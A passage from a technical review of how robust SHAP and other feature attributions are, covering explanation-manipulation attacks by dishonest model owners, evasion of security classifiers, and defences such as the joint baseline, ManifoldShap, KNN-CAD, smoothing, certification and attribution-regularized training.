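Rare values cause a similar error. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, the model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, so a third feature, x₃, has no effect. The three features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The input to explain is (3, −3, 10), whose third value is far outside the usual range. The data used to estimate the conditional distributions include this input.

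- Given only x₁ = 3, the expected output is about 30. The same is true given only x₂ = −3.
- Given only x₃ = 10, the estimate relies on the one example with such a value, which is the input itself. The expected output is about 60.
- Any two features together also give about 60.

The Shapley formula then gives about 15 to each feature the model uses and 30 to the one it doesn't use. With one way of estimating the conditional distributions, the error nearly disappeared once there were more than 10,000 data points, but with the surrogate, the unused feature still ranked above the others at 100,000.

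### T-robustness and the joint baseline

Yeh and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an owner can manipulate a value function. It concerns changes to the model, unlike the bounds by Lin, Covert and Lee, which concern changes to the input. Let p(x) be the density of the data at x, which is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. A value function v is strongly T-robust if, for any two models f₁ and f₂ and any density p,

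max over x of |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · p(x) ≤ ε

always implies that, for every coalition S,

|v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ Tε

Here v₁ and v₂ are the coalition values for the two models. The first condition lets the models differ a lot only where data are rare. With ε = 0.01, they can differ by at most 0.02 where the density is 0.5, but by up to 1 where it is 0.01. T-robustness limits how much these differences can affect the explanation.

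Neither the baseline rule nor the conditional rule is T-robust for any finite T. Yeh and colleagues prove this with two independent features that follow the standard normal distribution:

1. The first model is f₁ = x₁, which ignores feature 2.
2. The second model is the same, except that it adds 1 whenever x₂ is exactly 3.
3. Take the input (0, 3) and the coalition that contains only feature 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the coalition value is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The conditional rule gives the same two values, because every case that matches x₂ = 3 receives the extra 1.
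4. The density where the models differ is at most about 0.0018. A change of 0.0018 in the first condition has therefore moved the coalition value by 1, so T must be at least 560 or so.
5. If the special value is 5 instead of 3, T must be at least 1.7 million. Rarer values push it up without limit.

Yeh and colleagues' solution is to multiply the model's output by the density. Their joint baseline value function is

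v(S) = f(h) · p(h)

where h is the hybrid that takes the features in S from the input and the rest from a fixed baseline. If two models satisfy the first condition, their values of f · p differ by at most ε at every point, so the joint baseline is T-robust with T = 1. Yeh and colleagues prove that it is the only value function that satisfies their full list of axioms.

They tested it on census data with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They biased the network by sex, then fine-tuned a copy so that sex had the opposite effect on unrealistic inputs. The two networks agreed on more than 99% of test cases. Baseline and marginal SHAP assigned sex a negative importance in the fine-tuned copy. With conditional SHAP, the importance of sex was less than half what it was in the original network, and with the joint baseline it was only slightly lower.

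The method also takes less time to prepare than conditional SHAP. For images from 50 classes, training a classifier to estimate the density took 74 seconds, while training a surrogate took 2,976 seconds. Explaining a single image took about 1,800 seconds with either method, which is far too slow for checking network traffic.

No missing-feature rule can be T-robust for every input while v(N), the value of the full coalition, equals the model's output. In the counterexample, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 1 at the input (0, 3). An explanation that obeys the sum rule has to reflect that difference, however rare the input is. The joint baseline avoids this conflict because its SHAP values add up to a difference in f · p instead of a difference in f.

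This could make the joint baseline a poor choice for a detector. If a tampered input lies in a region with a density of 0.001, changing its score from 0.9 to 0.1 would change the total of the SHAP values by only 0.0008. The explanation would mostly reflect how rare the input is, which the density estimate already gives without SHAP.

### Keeping only the realistic hybrids

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the joint baseline explains the wrong function. In their example, the features are again independent and standard normal, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels when the model is multiplied by the density. A version of the joint baseline that averages over many baselines then gives no credit to feature 1, the only feature the model uses.

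Their alternative, ManifoldShap, averages the model's output over the same hybrids as the marginal rule but leaves out any that fall outside a chosen region. If four hybrids score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 and the last two are outside the region, the coalition value is 0.85 instead of 0.5. The owner can't affect the result by changing the model outside the region. Taufiq and colleagues base a second definition of robustness on this property, requiring that any model change that is small inside the region has a limited effect. ManifoldShap satisfies this definition, but the marginal, conditional and joint baseline value functions don't.

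One experiment compared marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85. The model at first used only feature 1. It was then changed to depend strongly on feature 2 as well, but only outside a region that held about 99.9% of the data. After the change, marginal SHAP ranked feature 2 first for more than half of the inputs, up from none, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%, up from 4%. Conditional SHAP ranked feature 2 first for more than 30% of inputs even before the change, when the model did not use that feature.

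On COMPAS, the dishonest model relied on race for real inputs and on irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The other methods ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. Conditional SHAP did so partly because Taufiq and colleagues had made those columns correlate with race.

Both tests favoured ManifoldShap because the owner and the defender used the same region. A real auditor would have to guess where the owner's model changes its behaviour. If the auditor's region is too large, it includes some of the manipulated outputs, and if it is too small, it excludes too much of the model's normal behaviour. ManifoldShap also requires the explained input to lie inside the region. An auditor can choose ordinary records to explain, but a detector has to process inputs chosen by an attacker,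 which may fall outside it.

### Filtering out suspicious queries

Carmichael and Scheirer keep SHAP's usual hybrids but remove those on which the model seems to behave oddly. Their method, KNN-CAD, looks up an input's nearest neighbours in a set of real data and compares the labels that the model gives them. Let d_same be the typical distance to neighbours with the same label as the input, and d_other the distance to neighbours with a different label. The score is

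d_other / (d_other + d_same)

If the same-label neighbours are at distance 1 and the others at distance 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are swapped, it is 0.25, which suggests that the label doesn't fit the input. If no neighbour has the same label, the score is 0.

KNN-CAD supports two tools. CAD-Detect compares the scores of real inputs with those of the explainer's hybrids. If the hybrids score much lower, the owner is probably switching models. CAD-Defend discards low-scoring hybrids and draws replacements until there are enough to calculate an explanation.

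CAD-Detect identified all five attacks on SHAP without flagging any of the three honest models, for any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. With only eight cases for each explainer, it isn't clear that a threshold chosen in advance would work on a new model, especially for LIME.

To test CAD-Defend, Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well SHAP's ranking matched the features the model used on real data. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The attacker's harmless model relied on one or two features.

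| Dataset | Harmless features | No attack | Attack | Attack with CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

CAD-Defend recovered all of the loss on German Credit. On COMPAS, it recovered most of the loss when the harmless model used one feature, but less than half when that model used two. On Communities and Crime, the attack barely changed the score, and CAD-Defend raised it well above its level without an attack, so the improvement can't come only from undoing the attack. Filtering also raised the honest model's score there, from 0.08 to 0.20.

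Carmichael and Scheirer used the existing attack, so their results don't show what would happen if an owner designed the switch with KNN-CAD in mind. They also note that they didn't consider an owner who cheats only some of the time.

### Combining SHAP with LIME

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The paper measures the owner's switch by its F1 score, which is 1 if the switch catches every synthetic input and never flags a real one. As the switch improved, SHAP began to fail gradually at an F1 of about 0.5, while LIME did not fail until about 0.75 and then failed quickly.

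On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy at identifying the sensitive feature stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's. Chauhan and colleagues used switches built for LIME or SHAP alone, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs one built for SHLIME.

Because SHLIME multiplies SHAP and LIME values, it also can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Values of −0.3 and −0.2 have the same product as 0.3 and 0.2. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues state that they lie between 0 and 1. The products also don't obey the sum rule. An owner may need to fool only one of the two methods, since a value near zero from either makes the product small. If race gets 0.4 from LIME but 0.01 from SHAP, the product is 0.004.

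### The price of realism in malware detection

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) argues that neither the marginal nor the conditional rule suits malware, because a program's features are so closely related. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program, changes its byte frequencies, its readable text and the apparent randomness of its contents all at once. Under the marginal rule, SHAP combines the byte frequencies of one program with the text of another, producing a set of features that may not occur in any real program.

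The conditional rule avoids such mixtures but gives credit to features that the classifier doesn't use. Mohseni and colleagues prove this for m features that each reveal the same hidden fact, such as whether a file is packed, when the classifier uses only one of them. Any one of these features determines the others, so only the first one added changes the expected output. Since each is equally likely to be added first, each gets 1/m of the credit.

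With m = 4 and a total credit of 0.8, each feature gets 0.2, so the three features the classifier ignores receive 0.6 together. Adding more redundant features to the dataset would further lower the used feature's share without changing the classifier's predictions.

The features don't have to be exact substitutes. Suppose that a classifier uses only feature B, while feature R is correlated with it. Mohseni and colleagues show that R's conditional SHAP value is

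φ_R = ½ × (average score among files with this value of R − average score among all files)

If files with the same value of R have an average score of 0.7 and the overall average is 0.5, R gets 0.1. In another dataset, files with that value of R might average 0.3 instead, and R would get −0.1. The classifier and the file are the same, but R now seems to be evidence that the file is harmless. A detector trained on normal conditional SHAP values from last year's files could therefore raise false alarms when the mix of files changes.

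Mohseni and colleagues looked for these effects in EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, three public datasets of features from Windows programs. Their classifiers had AUCs between 0.953 and 0.996. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, byte frequencies, text strings and byte randomness were strongly related, especially in BODMAS. In EMBER-2024, the main pattern was that features describing a program's structure were more informative together than separately.

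They tested redundancy only on EMBER-2018, by adding exact copies of features. When they paired 20 features with one copy each, the originals' total credit under LightGBM, a tree-model library, fell by 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06. This is very close to the 50% loss that the proof predicts for m = 2. As they increased the number of copies to 100, the loss averaged 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. XGBoost's results were erratic, with losses above 80% for some groups of features and gains for others.

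The 49.5% result supports the proof less directly than it appears to. Mohseni and colleagues describe the classifiers as fixed, but they explain the results by how LightGBM and XGBoost choose between duplicate features when building trees, which implies they retrained the classifiers with the copies included. If a retrained classifier uses a copy, SHAP should give that copy credit. The proof is about credit for features that the classifier ignores, and it holds regardless of the experiment's result.

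Unrealistic hybrids are also useful. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* shows that a feature with a small total SHAP value can be safely dropped if the total covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Such inputs help to show what a model depends on, which is why a dishonest model owner wants to recognize them.

### Attacks on security classifiers

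In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tested six attacks on explanations, using datasets on phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent shopping sites. All six aim to change the explanation without changing the prediction. In the first four, the attacker tries to hide the importance of one "protected" feature, such as whether a website uses HTTPS.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result |
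|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | The model's scores | Hid the feature on every dataset, though two variants failed |
| Scaffolding (the two-model switch) | The model's behaviour on synthetic inputs | Worked on every dataset |
| Makrut | The model's parameters | Reduced the feature's importance in LIME |
| Biased sampling | SHAP's background data | Worked best with SHAP's linear and deep explainers |
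| "Data poisoning" | One input | Hardly changed the feature ranking |
| "Black box" | One input | Succeeded on 8% of shopping-site samples and on none elsewhere |

Mia and Pritom list a possible defence for each attack, such as filtering the data or retraining on altered examples, but didn't measure how well any of these defences works. They considered the available defences reliable for only two of the attacks, scaffolding and biased sampling. Their experiments show that attackers can manipulate SHAP in security applications, but don't show whether more realistic hybrids would prevent this.

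The two attacks that alter a single input are closest to evasion, and both did badly. After the "data poisoning" attack, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations was at least 0.92. The "black box" attack took 1.9 to 22 hours for 50 samples and gave some features impossible values, such as a domain name with a fractional number of characters.

This is weak evidence that SHAP resists altered inputs. Mia and Pritom had no code for the "black box" attack and wrote their own version, whereas the attack's inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on a malware dataset. They also ran it against gradient-based explainers, not SHAP. An evader would need the version of the attack that changes both the label and the explanation, but they tested only the version that keeps the label.

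### An evader is a different opponent

None of the tests above included an evasion attack on a detector that uses SHAP. Yeh, Taufiq, Carmichael, Chauhan and their colleagues built their defences against an owner who controls the model. Carmichael and Scheirer call attacks that target the model and explainer together "tangential" to their work.

In an evasion attack, the defender owns the model and has no reason to make it behave differently on hybrids, so making the hybrids harder to recognise achieves nothing. Realistic filling-in helps only if it makes the explanation of an altered input look less normal.

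It might do so when an attacker changes one feature and leaves a related one alone. Suppose that two features are both 1 in every malicious file and both 0 in every harmless file, and that half of all files are malicious. The classifier outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. An attacker takes a malicious file and changes feature 1 to 0, so the classifier labels it harmless. The SHAP values of the two features are then as follows:

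| File | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless file (0, 0) | −0.5 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| Altered malicious file (0, 1) | −0.5 and 0 | −0.75 and 0.25 |

Marginal SHAP gives both files the same explanation, so a detector couldn't tell them apart. Conditional SHAP gives them different explanations because feature 2 still indicates malware. Here, the credit given to unused features, which Mohseni and colleagues criticize, would help the detector. KNN-CAD might also help if a defender applied it to incoming files rather than to SHAP's hybrids, since a malicious file with a harmless label may still have mostly malicious neighbours.

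A simple rule requiring the two features to match would catch the same file without SHAP, and an attacker who changed both features would pass either check.

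## Do smoothing, averaging and training make attributions stable?

Smoothing, averaging and special training can make attributions more stable, but researchers have shown this mostly for image attributions, not for SHAP values. A method that changes only the explainer leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before, while one that changes the classifier can protect both the label and the explanation.

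### Smoothing an explanation

Smoothing takes three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh random noise to each.
2. Compute an attribution for every copy.
3. Combine the attributions, feature by feature, using a mean, a median or a vote.

SmoothGrad takes the mean of the gradients from noisy copies of an input. The smoothing method MeTFA builds on the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five noisy copies give a feature the values 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 1.50. The mean is 0.46 and the median is 0.21. If the last value were 0.20 instead, both would be 0.20.

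The median has two drawbacks for SHAP. First, it can break the sum rule. If three copies give three features the values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every copy's total is 1, but all three medians are 0. Second, the median can still jump. In the earlier decision tree example, moving feature 2 across its threshold of 0.3 cut feature 1's SHAP value from 1 to 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to feature 2. The vote is on whether feature 1's SHAP value is above 0.75, and it gives an answer only with at least 75% agreement.

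| Feature 2 | Mean SHAP value of feature 1 | Median | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.79 | 1 | 58% yes, so no answer |
| 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 42% yes, so no answer |

Taking the mean reduces a jump of 0.5 to a change of 0.08. The median still jumps by 0.5, because the majority of copies switches sides at 0.30. The vote produces no result near the threshold, where the SHAP value is unstable.

### From votes to a certificate

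Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, used votes like these to certify individual pixels. Earlier certificates, starting with work by Levine and colleagues in 2019, covered only a similarity score for the whole image. The newer method works on any attribution method:

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the image 100 times.
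2. Compute an attribution for each noisy image, and mark the top K% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. For each pixel, count the votes. If a statistical test shows that more than a share τ of all possible noisy images would give the same answer, certify that answer. Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. If a share p of the noisy copies of an image mark a pixel as important, then for any other image at Euclidean distance r, the share is at least

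Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.75 and σ = 0.15, the share is at least 63% at a distance of 0.05 and just over 50% at a distance of 0.10. The majority therefore cannot change within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

Anani and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give R = 0.10. Raising τ to 0.9 would increase R to 0.19, but fewer pixels would qualify. More noise also increases R, but makes the votes less likely to agree. Because 100 votes are only a sample, at least 89 of them, rather than just 75, have to agree to certify one pixel with 99.9% confidence.

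The theorem that Anani and colleagues rely on states that a certified pixel keeps its certified answer everywhere within R. The overlap argument proves slightly less, because a pixel with 76% of the votes could drop to 52% at a distance of 0.10, where the same procedure would abstain. An attacker within the radius can therefore make the procedure abstain on a certified pixel, but can't change the pixel from important to unimportant.

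A certified radius of 0.10 is small for an image. Each test image had 150,528 colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, shifting every one by 8/255, a common limit in attack research, gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 12, or about 120 times the certified radius.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers using 100 images. SHAP was not included, and the method nearest to it was RISE, which hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel based on the output when that pixel is visible. When the methods scored individual input pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network, came second. The other methods that work backwards through the network had almost no certified pixels.

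An explanation can have a high share of certified pixels without being useful. On one network, plain gradients computed at the last layer scored very well because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, which is close to the constant explainer described earlier. In a test with four pictures side by side, they were no better than chance at pointing to the right one.

### Soft stability

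Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different kind of stability. They treat an explanation as a selection of important features and test whether the prediction stays the same when the classifier is given a few more. In one of their examples, a classifier recognized a loggerhead turtle from the image patches that LIME had selected, but predicted "coral reef" when given three more patches.

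An explanation is "hard stable" up to r if adding up to r features to it never changes the prediction. Checking every possible addition soon becomes impractical as r grows. Jin and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and selected the top 49, which left 147 hidden. There are 10,879 ways to reveal up to two of the hidden patches, and 529,544 ways to reveal up to three.

Soft stability instead measures the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, the procedure draws N random additions, runs the classifier on each, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if

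N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, N is 150, regardless of how many features the input has. If none of just 22 sampled additions changes the prediction, one can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it.

An older way to certify hard stability replaces the classifier with its average output over random masks, which keep each feature with probability λ. The certified number of extra features is at most

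(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. Their difference can't exceed 1, so certifying even two extra features requires λ of 0.25 or less. The classifier then sees an average of 49 of the 196 patches, and its accuracy suffers. The sampling estimate doesn't depend on λ, so a defender can use the original classifier or smooth it only mildly. With λ = 0.5, the classifier still sees 98 patches on average, which is why mild smoothing costs less accuracy.

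Mild smoothing still tends to improve stability because it weakens interactions between features. An effect that requires k particular features to be present is multiplied by λᵏ, so with λ = 0.5, a three-feature effect falls to an eighth of its size. In the experiments, smoothing with λ of at least 0.5 generally raised stability. Accuracy fell more gradually for transformers than for the other networks, probably because transformers are already trained with parts of the input hidden.

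Jin and colleagues did test SHAP. On image classifiers, SHAP and LIME gave the most stable selections, ahead of two gradient-based methods and random choice. On the language model RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

This result doesn't show that SHAP values stay the same when an attacker alters the input, because soft stability doesn't involve changing feature values or recomputing the explanation. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when feature 1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and an input has a value of 0.51 for that feature. The explanation "feature 1" is perfectly stable because revealing other features never changes the label, but lowering feature 1 by 0.02 does. The guarantee also concerns random additions of features, and Jin and colleagues caution that their certificates are statistical, not adversarial. If 95% of additions leave the label unchanged, an attacker can look for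 one of the other 5%.

### Averaging different explainers

A defender can also average several explanation methods instead of several noisy copies. Rieger and Hansen (2019) argued in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* that this reduces error. They assume a "true" explanation and prove that the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the methods. For example, if the true value is 0.3 and two methods give 0.3 and 0.6, their squared errors are 0 and 0.09, which average 0.045. The average of the two methods is 0.45, which has a squared error of 0.0225. This is lower than the average error but higher than the error of the better method. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the methods share.

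They tested an average of LRP, guided backpropagation and plain gradients on 100 images. The attacker knew which methods were in the average and tried to make the explanation resemble that of another image without visibly changing the input or the output. The table shows how much the attack increased this resemblance, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Increase in correlation | Increase in overlap of top 10% of pixels |
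|---|---|---|
| Average of three | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |

The average was harder to manipulate, but an increase in correlation of 0.54 is still large. On a third measure, squared error, the average was barely better than the plain gradient. The experiment did not include SHAP or attacks on the label.

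### Penalizing unstable attributions

Training can make explanations steadier without extra work each time a defender uses the classifier. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, added a penalty to the training loss. For each example x, an attack searches nearby for an input x′ that maximizes

‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

IG (integrated gradients) divides the change in loss between x and x′ among the features, and the formula sums the absolute values of these shares. Training adjusts the network to keep this sum small.

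If the formula added the signed values instead, they would sum to the change in loss, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). Adding the largest such change to the original loss gives

ℓ(x) + max[ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x′)

which is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. The absolute values make a difference when changes cancel out. If an attack adds 0.6 to the loss through one pixel and removes 0.5 through another, adversarial training counts 0.1, while the attribution penalty counts 1.1. For one-layer networks with common loss functions, the two methods coincide. Two papers from the following year also treat robust labels and robust attributions as related training goals: *FAR* (2020) presents a framework that includes both, and *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) describes the second as an extension of the first.

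The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of flowers. The last column gives the share of the most important pixels that stayed the same under an attack on the explanation.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under attack | Top pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0% | 47% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 92% | 63% |
| MNIST | Attribution penalty | 81% | 71% |
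| MNIST | Both | 88% | 72% |
| Flowers | Ordinary | 0% | 8% |
| Flowers | Adversarial | 42% | 56% |
| Flowers | Attribution penalty | 24% | 65% |
| Flowers | Both | 47% | 66% |

Adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement in explanations on the flower images and more than half of it on MNIST. Adding the penalty improved explanations further but made training harder. The penalty requires second derivatives, which Chen, Wu and colleagues found unstable in deep networks. When training on MNIST stopped, the penalty was still 10 to 20, while the ordinary loss was about 1.

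### Does a robust explanation make a robust classifier?

*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that robust networks tend to be more interpretable, and examines whether making a network's gradients interpretable also makes it more robust. Boopathy and colleagues tested a related idea by training classifiers to keep their explanations steady, without adversarial training. They used class activation maps (CAM), which are heat maps whose values add up to the class score, apart from a scaling factor. They penalised changes in the maps for both the true label and wrong labels, giving more weight to the likelier wrong labels.

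The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 200-step PGD attack, for different limits on the change to each pixel value. Training used a limit of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Adversarial | 72% | 49% | 17% | 9% |
| Penalty on the true label's map only | 69% | 36% | 7% | 3% |
| Penalty on both kinds of map | 74% | 49% | 27% | 21% |

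Steadier explanations made this classifier harder to fool. Penalizing only the true label's map helped at 4/255 but hardly at all at 8/255. Penalizing both kinds of map raised accuracy at 8/255 from 6% to 27%. By the two-class inequality described earlier, an attack can't change the label without changing at least one of the two maps, so penalizing both restricts the classifier's scores as well as its explanations.

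The advantage over adversarial training is less certain. The test used 200 images, so the gap between 27% and 17% is only 20 images. The adversarially trained classifier also seems weak, since a later study got 35% from a small network at the same limit, though with a 10-step attack. On MNIST, adversarial training reached 89% at the training limit, while the two versions of the new penalty reached 79% and 85%. They beat adversarial training only against attacks larger than those used in training.

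Boopathy and colleagues also retested the penalty on integrated gradients. Without adversarial training, a small MNIST network trained with the penalty was 0.5% accurate under attack, far below the 81% that Chen, Wu and colleagues had reported. With adversarial training, accuracy was 88%, matching the earlier result. The attacks and networks may have differed, but the penalty alone doesn't look like a dependable defence of the label.

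The later study argues that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training came with an extra term that either penalized or rewarded changes in the explanation under random noise. Explanation robustness here means the distance that remains between an image's explanation and the attacker's target after the attack, so larger is better. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

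| Extra term | Accuracy under attack | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Penalizes change | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Rewards change | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |

(Distances are in units of 10⁻⁷.)

Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that explanation robustness can change a lot while label robustness stays the same, and that penalizing change makes explanations less robust. The last column suggests a simpler interpretation. The penalty had brought the explanations of different images much closer together before the attack, which then closed about the same share of the gap in all three networks. The absolute distance can't distinguish an explanation that is easy to manipulate from one that resembles all the others. There is also a problem with some of the accuracy figures. A working attack shouldn't raise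 accuracy, but on a dataset of clothing images the small network was more accurate under attack (74%) than without one (63%).

The study still shows that training can reshape explanations without changing how easily an attacker can fool the classifier. Its training term used random noise and the explanation for a single label, whereas Boopathy and colleagues' penalty used a worst-case search and explanations for several labels, which ties the explanation much more closely to the classifier's scores.

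### Larger learning rates

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that a large learning rate can make gradient attributions more stable without any penalty term. The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½aw², where w is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1, a gentle minimum with a = 5 halves the distance at every step. A sharp minimum with a = 30 multiplies it by −2, so training overshoots further each time and moves away from that minimum. A large learning rate therefore favours minima where the loss curves gently as the weights change.

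Attributions depend on changes in the input, not the weights, so the argument needs a link between the two. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove one under simplifying assumptions, such as a smooth loss and training close to convergence. In expectation, the loss of a network trained with the higher learning rate also curves less as the input changes. The gradient, and therefore a gradient attribution, then changes more slowly.

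The experiment used two networks trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is the largest change an attack could find in the attribution's direction, with a maximum of about 2. The attack's search also penalizes changes in the network's output.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
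| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |

The large learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty, and training with the penalty took roughly four times as long. Replacing the ResNet50's activation functions after training reduced sensitivity to 0.00 but also cut accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The benefit often did not carry over to attributions based on a transformer's attention weights, and could reverse.

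It may not carry over to SHAP either. SHAP's stability depends on how steep the model is, not on how much its slope changes. The model f = 100x has a gradient of 100 everywhere, but with a baseline of 0, its SHAP value at x is 100x, so moving x by 0.01 changes the SHAP value by 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't test SHAP itself, though they tested several gradient methods, including DeepLIFT, which Deep SHAP extends. Their main experiments also don't measure how easily an attacker can change the label.

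### What the methods cost

| Method | Evidence for SHAP | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Certified pixels (Anani and colleagues) | None; 12 other image attributions | 100 attributions instead of 1 |
| Soft stability (Jin and colleagues) | Yes, for revealing features | 150 model runs, or 4,800 if each run averages 32 masks |
| Averaged explainers (Rieger and Hansen) | None; gradient methods and LRP | 3 attributions instead of 1 |
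| Attribution penalties (Chen, Wu and colleagues; Boopathy and colleagues) | None; integrated gradients and CAM | None, but training is slower |
| Large learning rate (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | None; gradient and attention methods | None |

Smoothing takes much more computation for SHAP than for gradients. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 100 noisy copies of an input take 200 passes. If KernelSHAP uses 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 200,000 model runs, and 100 noisy copies take 20 million. TreeSHAP would take far less computation because it doesn't sample coalitions.

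### Hardening the explainer or the model

Lowering the model's Lipschitz constant L protects both the label and the explanation. If the input moves by a distance ε, the score moves by at most Lε and, with a fixed baseline, no SHAP value moves by more than 2Lε. For example, a malicious file might have a score of 0.9, with a decision threshold of 0.5 and an attack of size 0.1. If L = 5, the score could fall to 0.4 and the file could pass as harmless. If L = 1, the score can't fall below 0.8, and no SHAP value can move by more than 0.2.

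Smoothing only the explainer does not change L. Suppose the classifier gives a malicious file and everything near it a score of 0.9, except in a small pocket where the score is 0.1. An attacker moves the file into the pocket, and the classifier labels it harmless. If 95% of the file's noisy copies fall outside the pocket, their average score is 0.86. With a starting value of 0.5, the smoothed SHAP values add up to 0.36, although the file's own score is 0.4 below the starting value. This happens because the smoothed values follow the sum rule for the average score, not for the score that the classifier used. Smoothing can therefore keep SHAP values steady while the label flips, so that they no longer explain the label.

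Anani and colleagues' certificate also holds for every change within the radius, including those that flip the label, so the certified pixels can look the same before and after a successful evasion. A detector might notice that the smoothed explanation and the label disagree, but comparing 0.1 with 0.86 would reveal this without SHAP.

A more direct defence is to use the average score for the label too. In the example, 0.86 is above the threshold, so the evasion fails. This is randomized smoothing of the classifier, which *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes as a way to certify labels. The explanation need not take more computation, because if the explainer adds the same noise to the baseline as to the input, the average of the SHAP values over noisy copies is exactly the SHAP value of the smoothed classifier.

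Smoothing also gives tree models a Lipschitz bound, which they otherwise lack. If a model's score lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every feature produces a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.4/σ, however abruptly the original score jumps. With σ = 0.5, the bound is 0.8, so an attack of size 0.1 can move the smoothed score by at most 0.08 and each SHAP value by at most 0.16. These limits apply to the exact average, so sampling adds some error. They don't apply to log-odds, which are unbounded.

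The noise can blur differences that the classifier needs, and it makes little sense for features such as protocol types or flag counts. Features on different scales also need different amounts of noise, and the 2022 overview describes versions of smoothing whose certified regions are wider in some directions than in others. Files that score near the threshold get little protection. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, a file that scores 0.9 is safe from any change smaller than 0.5, but one that scores 0.55 is safe only from changes smaller than about 0.06.

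## What does EnsembleSHAP guarantee?

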